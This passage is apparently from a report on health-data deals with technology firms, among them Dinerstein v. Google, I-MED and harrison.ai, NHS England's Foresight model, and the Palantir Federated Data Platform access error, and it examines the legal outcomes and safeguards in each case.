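Dinerstein sued in 2019 on behalf of everyone whose records the university had sent. His complaint also alleged that other hospitals had turned Google down, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Update from LitLand* (2019). HIPAA does not let patients sue over violations, so his strongest claim was that the university had broken its contract with him.

The contract was a form he had signed on admission. In it, he agreed that the university could use his information for approved research posing minimal risk, that the research might have commercial value, and that he would receive none of the money. The university also promised in the form to follow federal law and its own privacy notice, in which it promised to get patients' written permission before selling their medical information.

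Pallmeyer found it plausible that the university had broken this promise. HIPAA defines a sale as giving someone protected information in exchange for direct or indirect remuneration, which need not be money. Google had granted the university a perpetual licence to use the trained models and their predictions in its own non-commercial research. HIPAA's research exception covers only a fee for the cost of preparing and sending the data, so it does not cover the licence. The university could not easily argue that the records were no longer protected information, because they still contained dates.

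She dismissed the case anyway, because Dinerstein had not shown that the breach cost him money. He argued that he had overpaid for treatment that was supposed to include privacy, but he could not say how much of his bill had paid for it. Illinois law rarely compensates people for distress over a broken contract. Pallmeyer also rejected his request for a royalty, finding that he had no property right in his medical information. His claim that Google had interfered with the contract failed because he had not shown that Google meant the university to break it, and the university had assured Google in writing that it was entitled to share the data. Finally, Pallmeyer declined to recognise a claim for breach of medical confidentiality, which some other states allow but Illinois courts had not recognised.

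The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled in July 2023 that Dinerstein lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. Pallmeyer had thought a broken promise or an invasion of privacy was enough, but the appeal judges required a concrete injury. They found none in the transfer of anonymised records and treated later re-identification as speculation, according to Midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC*. Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) quotes their conclusion that he was challenging "the lawfulness of an event that caused him no harm". The judges also pointed to the form in which he had consented to research.

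The judges decided who may sue and left open whether the licence had turned the transfer into a sale. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, read too much into the ruling when it concluded that the holder of such data is liable only for "some bad intent or actual bad act". The firm also wrote that there was no evidence of faulty anonymisation, but the case ended before Dinerstein could demand any. Two district judges, in New York and Washington, D.C., have since rejected the Seventh Circuit's approach to contract claims, according to Garmisa. A patient suing there might get further than Dinerstein and still recover nothing, for the reasons Pallmeyer gave. In England, *Prismall v Google* also failed because the lawyers could not show enough harm to each patient, not because a court had approved the transfer.

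### I-MED and harrison.ai

In September 2024 the Australian news site Crikey reported that I-MED had given patients' scans to harrison.ai, an AI company in Sydney, without the patients' consent. The two companies had formed a joint venture, Annalise.ai, to build software that reads scans. The software can check a chest X-ray in under ten seconds, according to InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup*.

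The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, made inquiries of the companies for about six months. According to its July 2025 *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, I-MED sent just under 30 million imaging sessions and a similar number of written reports between April 2020 and January 2022. I-MED did not tell the patients or ask their permission. Early coverage, such as Information Age's *Patient data used to train Aussie startup's AI*, had put the number of scans far lower, in the hundreds of thousands.

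The commissioner, Carly Kind, nevertheless took no action. Australia's Privacy Act applies only to information about a person who is reasonably identifiable. I-MED argued that patients were no longer reasonably identifiable from its data, so it had no duty to notify them or seek their consent. Kind agreed. She accepted that some risk of re-identification remained, but data fall outside the Act if identifying someone is so impractical that there is almost no likelihood of it happening.

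I-MED did more to protect patients' identities than the University of Chicago seems to have done. It scanned the records with text-recognition software and replaced patient numbers, names, addresses and telephone numbers with hashes. It grouped unusual values together to hide outliers, and blacked out any text in or near the edge of an image, because such text can reveal patients' details in published X-rays. It also moved each date to a random one within a set number of years, which would defeat the search in the Chicago example. The OAIC's report does not specify whether I-MED moved all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which would preserve the gaps between visits. I-MED's contract prohibited Annalise.ai from re-identifying patients or passing the data on, and required it to report any personal information it received by mistake.

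Annalise.ai did receive some identifiable data. It reported a very small number of cases in which the de-identification process had failed, and the companies deleted the data or de-identified it. Kind considered these cases minor. Annalise.ai found and reported the errors itself, which counts in the companies' favour. The contract required it to do so, but nobody outside the companies could have checked that it did.

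Kind based her decision on limited evidence, closing the case after preliminary inquiries without opening a full investigation. Her staff found nothing identifiable in data samples the companies had supplied, but the report describes no attempt to match the samples with other information. Kind wrote that the report was not an endorsement of I-MED and that she could still investigate. Her test also depends on the cost and difficulty of identifying patients, which fall as software gets better at reading notes and matching records. A judgement that was sound for data shared in 2020 may therefore stop being sound while a company still has its copy. The outcome had not changed by August 2026, when Australia's medicines regulator released a ministerial briefing, TGA (2026), that still gave Kind's decision as the outcome.

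Kind had praised I-MED's planning, and I-MED's *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* welcomed her report. But in 2024 angry patients were reportedly avoiding I-MED's clinics, according to the academic commentary *An imaging company gave its patients' X-rays and CT scans*. I-MED's privacy policy had mentioned sharing data with "research bodies as authorised by Australian law", which few readers would have taken to mean a commercial AI venture. The policy, *Your privacy*, now tells patients that I-MED may de-identify their information for data projects and directs them to a page describing these projects.

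### The three deals compared

| | Ascension | University of Chicago | I-MED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Identifiable; about 50 million patients | No names, but dates and notes; every adult patient over six and a half years | De-identified; just under 30 million imaging sessions |
| Legal permission | Contract with a business associate | Research rules on limited data sets and ethics approval | Privacy Act does not cover de-identified data |
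| Notice to patients | General privacy notice | General privacy notice and a form mentioning research | None |
| Purpose | Storage, and a search tool for Ascension's own doctors | Research on predicting medical events | Training a commercial product |
| Benefit to the company | Fees, and a first hospital in which to try the tool | Trained models; a patent application | Training data |
| Remedy for patients | Federal inquiry with no announced result | Lawsuit dismissed | Inquiries closed without action |

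Project Nightingale, which gave Google records with patients' names, caused the loudest protest even though its purpose was the closest to patients' own care. I-MED's data had the least identifying detail and the most commercial purpose, and the protest there was about using patients' data without asking them. A hospital that reassures patients only about security or only about purpose will therefore leave some of them unsatisfied.

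The University of Chicago gave the most notice, since Dinerstein had signed a form that mentioned both research and commercial value. The form did not mention Google, and he could hardly have negotiated its terms while being admitted to hospital, but it did help the university in court. The case fits O'Neill's complaint that consent forms can protect the institution without informing the patient.

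Patients got no legal remedy in any of the three cases, largely because of the same rules that made the deals lawful. HIPAA leaves enforcement to the health department and state attorneys general. The Australian regulator lost its authority over the scans once I-MED had de-identified them well enough. Neither law gives patients a way to pursue an objection to what their data is used for, rather than how it is secured.

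The companies avoided penalties because the deals were lawful, but they still drew suspicion. How much trust they lost is less clear. The evidence is leaks by worried staff, letters from politicians, one lawsuit, and unquantified reports of patients avoiding I-MED. Most of Ascension's patients may never have heard of Project Nightingale.

### Would asking for consent have blocked the tools?

When the senators asked whether Ascension's patients could opt out, Google replied that patients do not choose whether their doctor uses a billing service or whether another company hosts their electronic record. It added that if some patients could keep their records out of the cloud, doctors would have to look in several places for one patient's history, which could endanger the patient. This is a good argument when doctors are using the records to treat people. A search tool with gaps could be worse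 than none, because a doctor who found no allergy listed might assume the patient had none.

There is also a case for pooling records on a large scale. Harvard Business Review's *Why Google's Move into Patient Information Is a Big Deal* (2019) anticipated that doctors would draw on the collective experience of treating a condition when treating a new patient who has it. They would have less of that experience to draw on if more people withheld their records.

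The safety argument does not apply to training. If one patient's X-ray is missing from Annalise.ai's training data, no doctor is misled about that patient. Asking patients would have been difficult for I-MED because there were so many of them, and because those who answered would probably have differed from those who did not in age, language or state of health. Software trained mostly on scans from people who answered might read other patients' scans less accurately. How serious this is depends on how many people refuse, which nobody can know without asking them. England will face the same question over Foresight, an AI model trained on de-identified NHS records.

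Telling patients would still have been reasonable. I-MED carries out more than six million procedures a year, and it could have mentioned the project when people booked and let them object to training without affecting their own care. England's national data opt-out already keeps patients' choices about data use separate from their care. A notice at booking would have missed people whose scans were already on file, but I-MED could have announced the project publicly for them.

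Telling people about a data deal carries a risk for the project. The NHS suspended care.data within weeks of starting to publicise it. Saying nothing is also risky, though a hospital's managers might think it safer, because large projects involve hundreds of staff and secrets of this kind tend to come out. HFMA thought that Google and Ascension would have faced much the same questions if they had announced Nightingale themselves, but in far better circumstances.

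## Safeguards introduced after 2017 and the Foresight model

England introduced most of its present safeguards for patient data between 2018 and 2020, soon after the ICO ruled against the Royal Free. Despite the timing, only two of them, a code of conduct for companies and a "no surprises" rule for the NHS, were strongly influenced by the DeepMind affair. The national data opt-out and the legal standing of the National Data Guardian (NDG) stem from care.data, the scheme for collecting GP records that the NHS suspended in 2014. The compulsory impact assessment came from the European Union.

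### What care.data left behind

Public objections to care.data went beyond its leaflet. In February 2014 newspapers reported that a predecessor of the national body running the scheme had supplied hospital records covering 47 million patients to a society of actuaries, for work on insurance pricing. Parliament responded in the Care Act 2014 by allowing the national body to release data only for health and care purposes. It also turned out that several hundred thousand people had asked the body not to pass on their identifiable records, and it had no system for carrying out their requests. In 2016 the ICO made it sign an undertaking to fix this.

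Ministers had asked Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, to design a choice about data sharing that people could understand. She reported in July 2016, and the government closed care.data on the same day. Her proposal became the national data opt-out, which opened on 25 May 2018. A patient registers it once, online or by phone, and health and care bodies across England have to apply it. Their deadline to comply slipped to July 2022, partly because of the pandemic.

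The opt-out applies only when a health body uses confidential patient information for research or planning without consent, which usually means with section 251 support. It does not apply to the patient's own care, uses that the law requires, work on outbreaks of infectious disease, or anonymised data. Caldicott herself recommended the exception for anonymised data, and it makes sense if the data really are anonymous, because using a record that identifies nobody does not breach confidentiality. But people who opt out may well believe that their records will not be used to train AI systems, and they are wrong if NHS England de-identifies the records first and treats the result as outside the opt-out.

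The older type 1 opt-out still exists alongside the national data opt-out. Patients register it with their GP practice, and it stops the practice from sending out their identifiable records for purposes beyond their care. Patients who want to limit the use of their records as much as possible need both.

Neither safeguard would have helped the Royal Free's patients in 2015, because the hospital classed the transfer to DeepMind as direct care, which no opt-out covers. The national opt-out has still proved useful as a standing way for patients to register mistrust. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months.

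### Rules for hospitals and companies

When Caldicott, the National Data Guardian (NDG), questioned the Royal Free in 2016, her office had no statutory basis. Ministers had promised one when they created the role in November 2014, so the DeepMind case was not the cause, though it illustrated the need. Under a 2018 Act, in force since April 2019, the NDG can issue guidance to which NHS bodies and their contractors must "have regard". This duty is weak because a hospital that has considered the guidance may depart from it if it has a reason. In June 2026 the NDG was waiting for NHS England to explain an inconsistency over access to its Federated Data Platform.

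The impact assessment requirement addresses a more specific failure, since the Royal Free began its assessment nine days after it signed the contract. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must finish the assessment before it starts any processing likely to put people at high risk, which includes large-scale use of health records. If it cannot reduce the risk, it must consult the regulator first. The EU adopted the regulation on 27 April 2016, two days before *New Scientist* published the Royal Free agreement, so the scandal did not prompt the rule. The regulation does not otherwise oblige a hospital to publish the assessment or show it to anyone outside, and a hospital that misjudges what patients expect can repeat that mistake in the assessment.

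The code of conduct for data-driven health and care technology has a clearer link to DeepMind. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI examined the Royal Free deal, raised concerns that hospitals were making such deals individually, and asked for a national framework. The Department of Health and Social Care published the code that September. It asked companies to show that their data suited the purpose, to explain what kind of algorithm they were building and how they would test it, and to define their commercial strategy. A few months earlier, DeepMind's own reviewers had pressed the company about its commercial strategy without getting an answer. The code might have helped them, but it was voluntary, and the department replaced it with a guide to good practice in 2021.

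In December 2020 Caldicott added an eighth principle to the seven that NHS staff already followed in handling confidential information. Under it, organisations should inform patients so that there are "no surprises" about how and why their information is used, or about their choices. The idea grew out of several cases in which organisations had relied too broadly on implied consent, the best known being the Royal Free's. The principle also applies when a health body has some other lawful permission, so a project can meet every legal condition for lifting the duty of confidence and still fail to meet the principle.

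### How a secure data environment works

All of these rules depend on people following them. A secure data environment, also called a trusted research environment, instead limits what researchers can do with the records.

The NHS adopted secure research environments nationally in two steps. In 2020 it opened one for research on the pandemic. *Linked electronic health records for research on a nationwide cohort* (Wood, Denholm and colleagues, 2021) describes its linked records on more than 54 million people in England. In 2021 the government tried again to collect GP records for planning and research, but the plan collapsed within weeks. Ministers promised not to restart it until researchers could work without taking data away, and in 2022 they made secure environments the default for research on NHS data.

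Teams apply to use particular datasets in NHS England's environment for a stated purpose. The Advisory Group for Data, whose independent members include specialists in ethics and information governance and a lay adviser, advises NHS England on the application. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) quotes rules under which applications for GP data also go to a Profession Advisory Group with members from the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). NHS England decides, and should then list the project in a public register.

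Approved researchers analyse records from which NHS England has removed names and NHS numbers. *It does what it says on the tin* (2026) explains that researchers in this type of environment typically work under supervision and without internet access, and that staff check results for the risk of disclosure before they leave the environment. A table of averages will normally pass, but a count of two patients with a rare disease in one town should not. The arrangement is awkward for researchers because they cannot interpret results with outside colleagues until staff have cleared them.

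British data bodies usually describe these controls as the Five Safes, a scheme that began at the Office for National Statistics.

| Test | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Only named, approved researchers get in | A researcher recognises someone |
| Safe projects | Advisers review the purpose before access | The project changes, or never reaches the advisers |
| Safe settings | Records stay inside; no internet | Someone sets the system up to allow downloads |
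| Safe data | Pseudonyms replace direct identifiers | An unusual history still points to one person |
| Safe outputs | Staff check results before release | A trained model is too large to check like a table |

The main risk this removes is that a company holds its own copy of the data and the health body relies on a contract to control it. The Royal Free, Chicago and I-MED all accepted that risk. Nobody has to ask whether an outside firm has deleted the data, and NHS England can see who is using the records and end their access the same day.

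The control over settings protects data only if it is configured properly. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a fierce attack on the leaders of several British data projects, UK Biobank, a research study of volunteers, said that it followed the Five Safes while its analysis platform had a function for downloading all the data.

Removing names does not make a medical history anonymous, because dates can identify a patient, which is why the dates of hospital stays mattered in the Chicago case. medConfidential gives the example of a mother of three. NHS England removes her children's dates of birth but keeps the dates of her maternity events, and that combination is almost certainly unique. Anyone who knows the children's birthdays could find her record and read the rest of it. Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, told ZME Science that it was "very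 hard with rich health data to give 100 per cent certainty" that nobody could be identified. The environment addresses this risk by restricting access and monitoring users.

Most AI research in such environments causes no trouble. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a language model on records from an environment covering 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. A regional data access group approved the study after an impact assessment and granted five months' access. The records held only coded entries, not doctors' free text.

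### What Foresight was

Foresight is a harder test, because the researchers at King's College London and University College London who built it avoided almost everything that had gone wrong at the Royal Free. They trained the first version, described in *Foresight* (2022), on doctors' notes from two London NHS trusts and a public American dataset. At one trust, a committee approved access and patients could opt out even of anonymised use.

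According to *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025), the national version started from Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for anyone to download. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text. For Foresight, the researchers turned each patient's coded history into a sequence of tokens, each representing an event such as a diagnosis, an operation or a prescription, and trained the model to predict the next one. Given a new patient's sequence, it can estimate how likely any event in its vocabulary is and when it might occur. The team hoped to use it to forecast demand for hospital services and identify high-risk groups.

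According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, Foresight's records ran from November 2018 to December 2023 and contained over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, from about 57 million people. The researchers' poster, *Foresight-SDE* by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gave 51 million patients and 13 billion events. The lower patient count presumably leaves out people whose records the team could not use.

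Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied the computing power. They had no access to the records or the model and no influence over the research questions, according to the researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025). The data and the model stayed in NHS England's environment. In *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'*, pharmaphorum reported that Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher, welcomed these controls when the project became public.

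Chris Tomlinson, who co-led the work at University College London, made a scientific case for using everyone's records. He argued that a model must be trained on records from patients with every condition to help them all, and that research often leaves out minority groups and people with rare diseases. Data from volunteers would probably have had the same gaps.

Patients had little say over whether their records were used to train Foresight. ZME Science reported that people who had told their GP practice not to share their records were left out of the GP data, but that this objection did not cover their hospital visits and vaccinations. NHS England did not apply the national data opt-out, and medConfidential accepts that the emergency rules for pandemic research allowed this. One person's record cannot be removed from a trained model, so patients who objected after training could not withdraw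 their data from it.

### Why the GPs objected

King's and its partners announced the project on 7 May 2025, with praise from two cabinet ministers. Doctors' leaders then realised that the training data included GP records that the NHS had collected for Covid-19 research.

That dataset dates from 2020. It covers 98% of GP practices in England, according to *Mental disorders, mortality following myocardial infarction*, one of many studies that have used it. GP records follow patients from practice to practice, so the dataset can include a person's whole medical history. Practices handed over the data in an emergency, on the understanding that researchers would use it only for Covid research.

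The BMA and RCGP's joint committee on GP computing wrote to NHS England in May to question whether Foresight was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The committee, which had not known about the project, asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the ICO, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. David Wrigley of the BMA said that patients needed to be confident that nobody would train AI on their conversations with a GP without full safeguards. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, said in a statement from RCGP (2025) that GPs, as data controllers for their patients' records, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope".

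The two GPs' bodies objected because they had agreed to one use of the records and found out about another from a publicity campaign. Carter and colleagues had made much the same criticism of care.data. Neither body was complaining about security. No company had the records, nobody alleged a leak, and both bodies would have objected even if the environment had been perfectly secure.

### What NHS England and the researchers replied

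NHS England defended the project while agreeing to pause it. A spokesperson said that the work came under a data sharing agreement with a research consortium assembled by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. The spokesperson added that the GPs' own Profession Advisory Group had reviewed this agreement. Only approved researchers had access, and NHS staff had to check results before they were released (Digital Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025).

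The claim about the GPs' group is probably true, but it does not answer the objection. Later minutes quoted by medConfidential show that the group discussed the consortium's application on 24 June 2020 and 28 July 2021. Foresight's national version began in 2023, and medConfidential searched the minutes of both advisory groups and found no discussion of it. The GPs' representatives had reviewed a broad programme on Covid and heart disease, and NHS England treated their review as if it covered an AI model that nobody had proposed at the time.

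The consortium approved Foresight through its own Approvals and Oversight Board, which decided whether each new project could go ahead. An ethics committee had also cleared the whole programme in 2020 to use "unconsented, whole-population, anonymous data" inside secure environments, according to another of the consortium's studies, *Mental disorders, receipt of cardiac care following myocardial infarction*. The researchers therefore had reason to think they had permission. They described the approval process as rigorous in King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), and members of the public had helped to review the project. That is more than DeepMind and the Royal Free did in 2015. But a few patient contributors to a research centre could hardly represent 57 million people, or the GPs who had supplied the records.

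The researchers' other defence was that Foresight was Covid research. The King's announcement describes the model as "currently restricted to COVID-related research", and NHS England's case study refers to predicting health outcomes after the pandemic. medConfidential alleges that the project's backers barely mentioned Covid when they briefed the press, and later edited web pages to stress it. The label describes the questions the team was allowed to ask better than it describes the model, which learned to predict any of 40,000 kinds of event and so is not specific to Covid. The British Heart Foundation's page *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* confirms that the team also hoped to widen the model's scope, so the restriction seems to have come from the terms of the data and not from the design.

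This difficulty will recur with general-purpose models. An ordinary study of heart attacks after Covid has a specific purpose that a reviewer can compare with the promise made to patients. A foundation model's uses are chosen after it has been trained on the patients' records. The agreement between DeepMind and the Royal Free had a similar problem with its "range of diagnoses and organ systems", though in that case a company had written the broad purpose into a contract.

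### The pause and the complaints

By early June 2025 NHS England had stopped the project and asked its data protection officer to review it. It had also ended the consortium's power to approve its own projects, according to the 5 June minutes of NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025). A week later the advisory group reviewed the new projects that the consortium had approved and was waiting to start. It did not support most of them, according to medConfidential. After the consortium rewrote its applications, the group still advised NHS England to check that any later change to the eight projects it had considered complied with the Covid rules. More than 100 earlier projects had gone through the consortium's own approval process. Many were probably unobjectionable Covid studies, but the public has no easy way to tell.

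The environment allowed NHS England to halt the work at once during the pause and keep the trained model in a locked folder on its system. DeepMind, by contrast, had kept the Royal Free's records while the regulators investigated. It is not known whether the Foresight model contains recoverable details about patients. medConfidential says the team had made no plan for proving that it does not, which would matter a good deal if anyone asked to take the model out of the environment.

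The ICO received a complaint from the BMA and then, in July 2025, a long one from medConfidential. The BMJ's *NHS England faces investigation over granting Foresight access to GP patient data* (2025) had reported an investigation by 9 June. The ICO does not appear to have published its conclusions, and it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model when someone requested it (ICO, 2025).

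The fullest account of the outcome comes from medConfidential, a party to the dispute. The Data Science Centre belongs to Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity, which told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions. The ICO accepted that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, and the complaint against the charity went no further. The ICO also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was Covid research. If this account is accurate, the ICO did what it had done in 2017, when it held the hospital responsible and made no finding against DeepMind.

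medConfidential thinks that HDR UK's account was wrong. It points to a preprint on Foresight that the team released in August 2026, which directs anyone wanting the data to the Data Science Centre and credits one of its leaders with having "coordinated approvals". Coordinating is not deciding, and an email address proves little. The consortium's written procedure, under which its board approved or rejected projects, is much stronger evidence that somebody other than NHS England was making the decisions.

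Foresight was still on hold in late 2026. According to passages of the preprint that medConfidential quotes, the researchers had trained several versions of the model before the pause, including one on the full dataset, and had begun to score its predictions of Covid outcomes. They had not yet asked NHS England to release any results, so outsiders cannot check how well the model predicts. medConfidential asks what the ministers were praising in May 2025. Much of the announcement was about what Foresight "could" do, which can be claimed without results, but NHS England went further in its case study, which said the model "demonstrates significant potential benefits".

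According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the Foresight team could ask the Advisory Group for Data to approve the project but had not done so by late 2026. The review should be straightforward if Foresight was Covid research all along, but the group's treatment of the consortium's other proposals suggests that it might not be.

The government has since loosened the promised limit on the use of the GP data, though not for Foresight. In 2026 Wes Streeting, then Health Secretary, signed a direction that allows UK Biobank to receive pandemic GP records, according to medConfidential's *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you*. The campaign group objects that GPs had no choice, and that a limit a minister can lift was never much of a promise. Both objections have some force, but Biobank's participants volunteered for a health study, and Streeting's direction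 is a formal decision that people can find, attribute to him and challenge. The nearest equivalent for Foresight was a 2020 entry for Covid research in NHS England's register, and that entry did not describe an AI model.

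## Palantir and the NHS Federated Data Platform

The Federated Data Platform depends on a contractor, the American firm Palantir, whereas Foresight's researchers worked inside the NHS's own computer system and no company received the records. Because it also serves hospitals across England, the platform is the largest test so far of the safeguards introduced after 2017. NHS England had written an impact assessment, published the contract and consulted advisory groups. The National Data Guardian (NDG) had gained the legal standing it lacked during the Royal Free affair. Even so, patients learned from a newspaper in May 2026 that Palantir's engineers could see identifiable records.

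Palantir is a data-analytics firm whose software combines an organisation's scattered data and uses AI to analyse them. Unlike OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it is not a laboratory that trains frontier models. Much of the anger about the platform concerns Palantir's politics and its military and immigration work, so the case is only indirect evidence about trust in AI.

### What the platform does

Hospital staff scheduling an operation may have to look in one system for what the patient needs and in another for a free theatre. The platform sits on top of such systems and gives staff a single view of them, according to Powell's *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. Each hospital trust and each integrated care board (ICB), the body that plans and pays for local services, has its own version and is the data controller for it. The platform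 does not copy everything into one central database. Staff use it to manage waiting lists, fill operating theatres and organise discharges.

NHS England runs a national version of the platform for planning, which is meant to use data that do not directly identify patients. For a small number of datasets, such as cancer waiting times and records of "virtual wards" (hospital care at home), NHS England removes the identifying details in a part of the platform called the National Data Integration Tenant. Records arrive there in identifiable form, so the tenant's administrators can potentially see whose they are.

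### The £330 million contract

In November 2023 NHS England awarded the Federated Data Platform contract to a consortium of Palantir, the consultancies Accenture, PwC and Carnall Farrar, and NECS, an NHS support organisation. Most accounts put its value at up to £330 million over seven years, though Computer Weekly has given higher figures. The contract began in March 2024. NHS England committed to only three years, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice, so the contract could run until March 2031.

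The contract's data terms are much tighter than those of the Royal Free's broadly worded 2015 agreement with DeepMind. Palantir's only right is to provide the platform to NHS users, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. The company cannot sell or market the data, even in anonymised form, or use them to develop its own products, for example by training an AI model. The data must stay in the UK. NHS England has published a version of the contract.

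The NHS owns whatever it commissions, including the Canonical Data Model, a standard way of representing things such as dates, beds and patients. Palantir keeps Foundry, the commercial product underneath. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Matt Hennessy, chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told MPs that the platform is like a bank vault in which each hospital has a safety deposit box and can use the bank's tools to build things. A hospital that changes banks takes its box but leaves behind some of the tools. Hospitals that had the weakest systems before joining are the most exposed to this loss, because they have built the most with Palantir's tools.

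### How the access error came to light

On 9 January 2026 NHS England published its impact assessment for the first version of the integration tenant (*NHS Federated Data Platform data protection impact assessment*, 2026). It wrote that only its own staff could see directly identifiable data in the tenant. The Information Commissioner's Office and the National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, had both reviewed the programme's assessment.

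On 11 May the *Financial Times* reported on an internal NHS England briefing note. Reuters' *Britain's NHS to grant Palantir contractors 'unlimited access' to patient data* (2026) reports that NHS England had agreed to create an "admin" role that would give outsiders, including Palantir staff, "unlimited access" to the tenant and the identifiable data in it. NHS England had previously approved access case by case. Digital Health's *Palantir to be granted 'unlimited access' to NHS patient data* adds that the change had raised concerns within NHS England about public trust. On 15 May, NHS England told one of its advisory groups that the published assessment contained an error about suppliers' access (minutes of NHS England's *Data Transformation Check and Challenge Group*).

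Byrne, the National Data Guardian, went public on 3 June after many people wrote to her through a campaign called Not With My NHS Data. She wrote of the contractors' access, "We were not aware of this," and asked NHS England to explain the discrepancy. She also asked it to consult her promptly whenever a programme decision changed in a way that might affect public trust.

In *NHS*, health minister Merron (2026) told the House of Lords on 10 June that three Palantir contractors had administrative permissions and 22 other outsiders had access limited to particular projects. Nineteen of the 22 worked for Palantir or its consortium, one for the IT firm Mastek and two for NHS trusts. By 15 June the number with project-limited access had risen to 33 engineers "from a variety of suppliers", according to NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*. NHS England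 says the numbers fluctuate because access is temporary. That is plausible, but a rise of half within days means published figures can quickly go out of date.

NHS England apologised and described how it controls access. The three Palantir engineers, who maintain the platform around the clock, need senior approval and government security clearance. NHS England reviews their access every three months. The other engineers can work only on the datasets and tasks assigned to them. A team at NHS England checks the logs monthly. The engineers could see identifiable data only to provide technical support, and NHS England says they do not do so routinely.

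This account is compatible with the phrase "unlimited access" because the phrase describes what the software lets an administrator open, while NHS England was describing what its rules allow. A log can show that an administrator has broken the rules, but only afterwards.

Ministers were less consistent about whether anything had changed. On 16 June Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister responsible, told the Health and Social Care Committee that she was "very sorry that happened" and that NHS England had only improved its description of who had access. She later said "It was not a mistake; it was a clarification of who has access", then conceded that the wording had been a mistake. The leaked note described a new role, and Byrne had treated the episode as a change in the programme. NHS England did not say in its response when the three engineers received their permissions, so outsiders cannot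 tell whether the assessment was wrong from the start or became wrong later.

The headline of Stan (2026), *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data*, goes further than the evidence. NHS England admitted an error and, once the story was out, denied nothing about the access. Ayub Bhayat, its director of data and analytics, told MPs that its website's FAQ had been clear on the point "since January 24", apparently meaning 2024. If so, NHS England had one accurate public document and one inaccurate one, which looks more like carelessness than concealment, although the inaccurate one was the formal assessment that the regulators reviewed.

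### Which safeguards missed the error

The error was in the impact assessment, the document meant to inform people about who will see their data. Byrne's office and the ICO both reviewed it without noticing the error. Byrne could hardly have caught it, because she has no power to investigate. The ICO had that power, but there is no sign that it compared the assessment with the list of people who had access.

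The audit logs did not help either. NHS England's auditors inspect what people do on the system, so they could do their job perfectly without discovering that a document on a public website misstated who those people were. Martin Wrigley, an MP who had read the contract, asked whether NHS England was "auditing NHS England". Bhayat said that it was, through a separate team, and that this was normal practice.

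A newspaper learned of the error when somebody showed it an internal note. After that, the official safeguards worked reasonably well. The NDG's questions led to a correction, an apology and a new privacy notice, and a question in the Lords produced the first headcount. NHS England also began reviewing suppliers' permissions to see which it could safely remove. It could probably have caught the error itself by comparing its access list with the published assessment each month, since it already had both.

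In an updated statement on 28 July, Byrne, the National Data Guardian, said she could not independently verify NHS England's position that the engineers' access was technically necessary. She wrote that the incident had shown "how quickly confidence erodes" when people are surprised by who can see their data, and that NHS data programmes must be run as a "trust project" before anything else. She still supported the platform's aims and said NHS England had generally taken her concerns seriously.

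The NDG's inability to check NHS England's account is the more lasting weakness. Despite its faults, DeepMind's review panel could send its own security testers into the company's data centre. The NDG has a stronger legal position but no equivalent technical help, so she could only report what NHS England had told her about the question patients most wanted answered.

The practical danger seems to have been small. The tenant held few datasets, the people concerned had security clearance, and no evidence has emerged that any of them misused a record. Large computer systems generally need administrators with wide permissions. NHS England could have said so in January, and the story would have been much less damaging.

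### Two committees and the break clause

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee made the first parliamentary call to drop Palantir in *Rewiring the state* (2026), on 3 June, the same day as Byrne's first statement. The committee was examining the government's dependence on a few large technology suppliers, and thought Palantir the most worrying example. Its *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) called the firm's growing role an "unacceptable point of weakness". The committee wanted ministers to use the contract's 2027 break clause and either build a replacement in-house or find a British supplier. It also wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*.

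The Health and Social Care Committee reached the same conclusion for different reasons. After its hearing in June, it wrote to Gill on 9 July that "serious mistrust" of Palantir could deter patients from sharing information, as Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026) reported. The committee also argued that other tools could deliver similar benefits, and noted that NHS England had acknowledged a lack of evidence for the benefits it claimed, according to Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform*. The health committee's case depends more on how patients see Palantir than the first committee's does, which would apply to any dominant foreign supplier.

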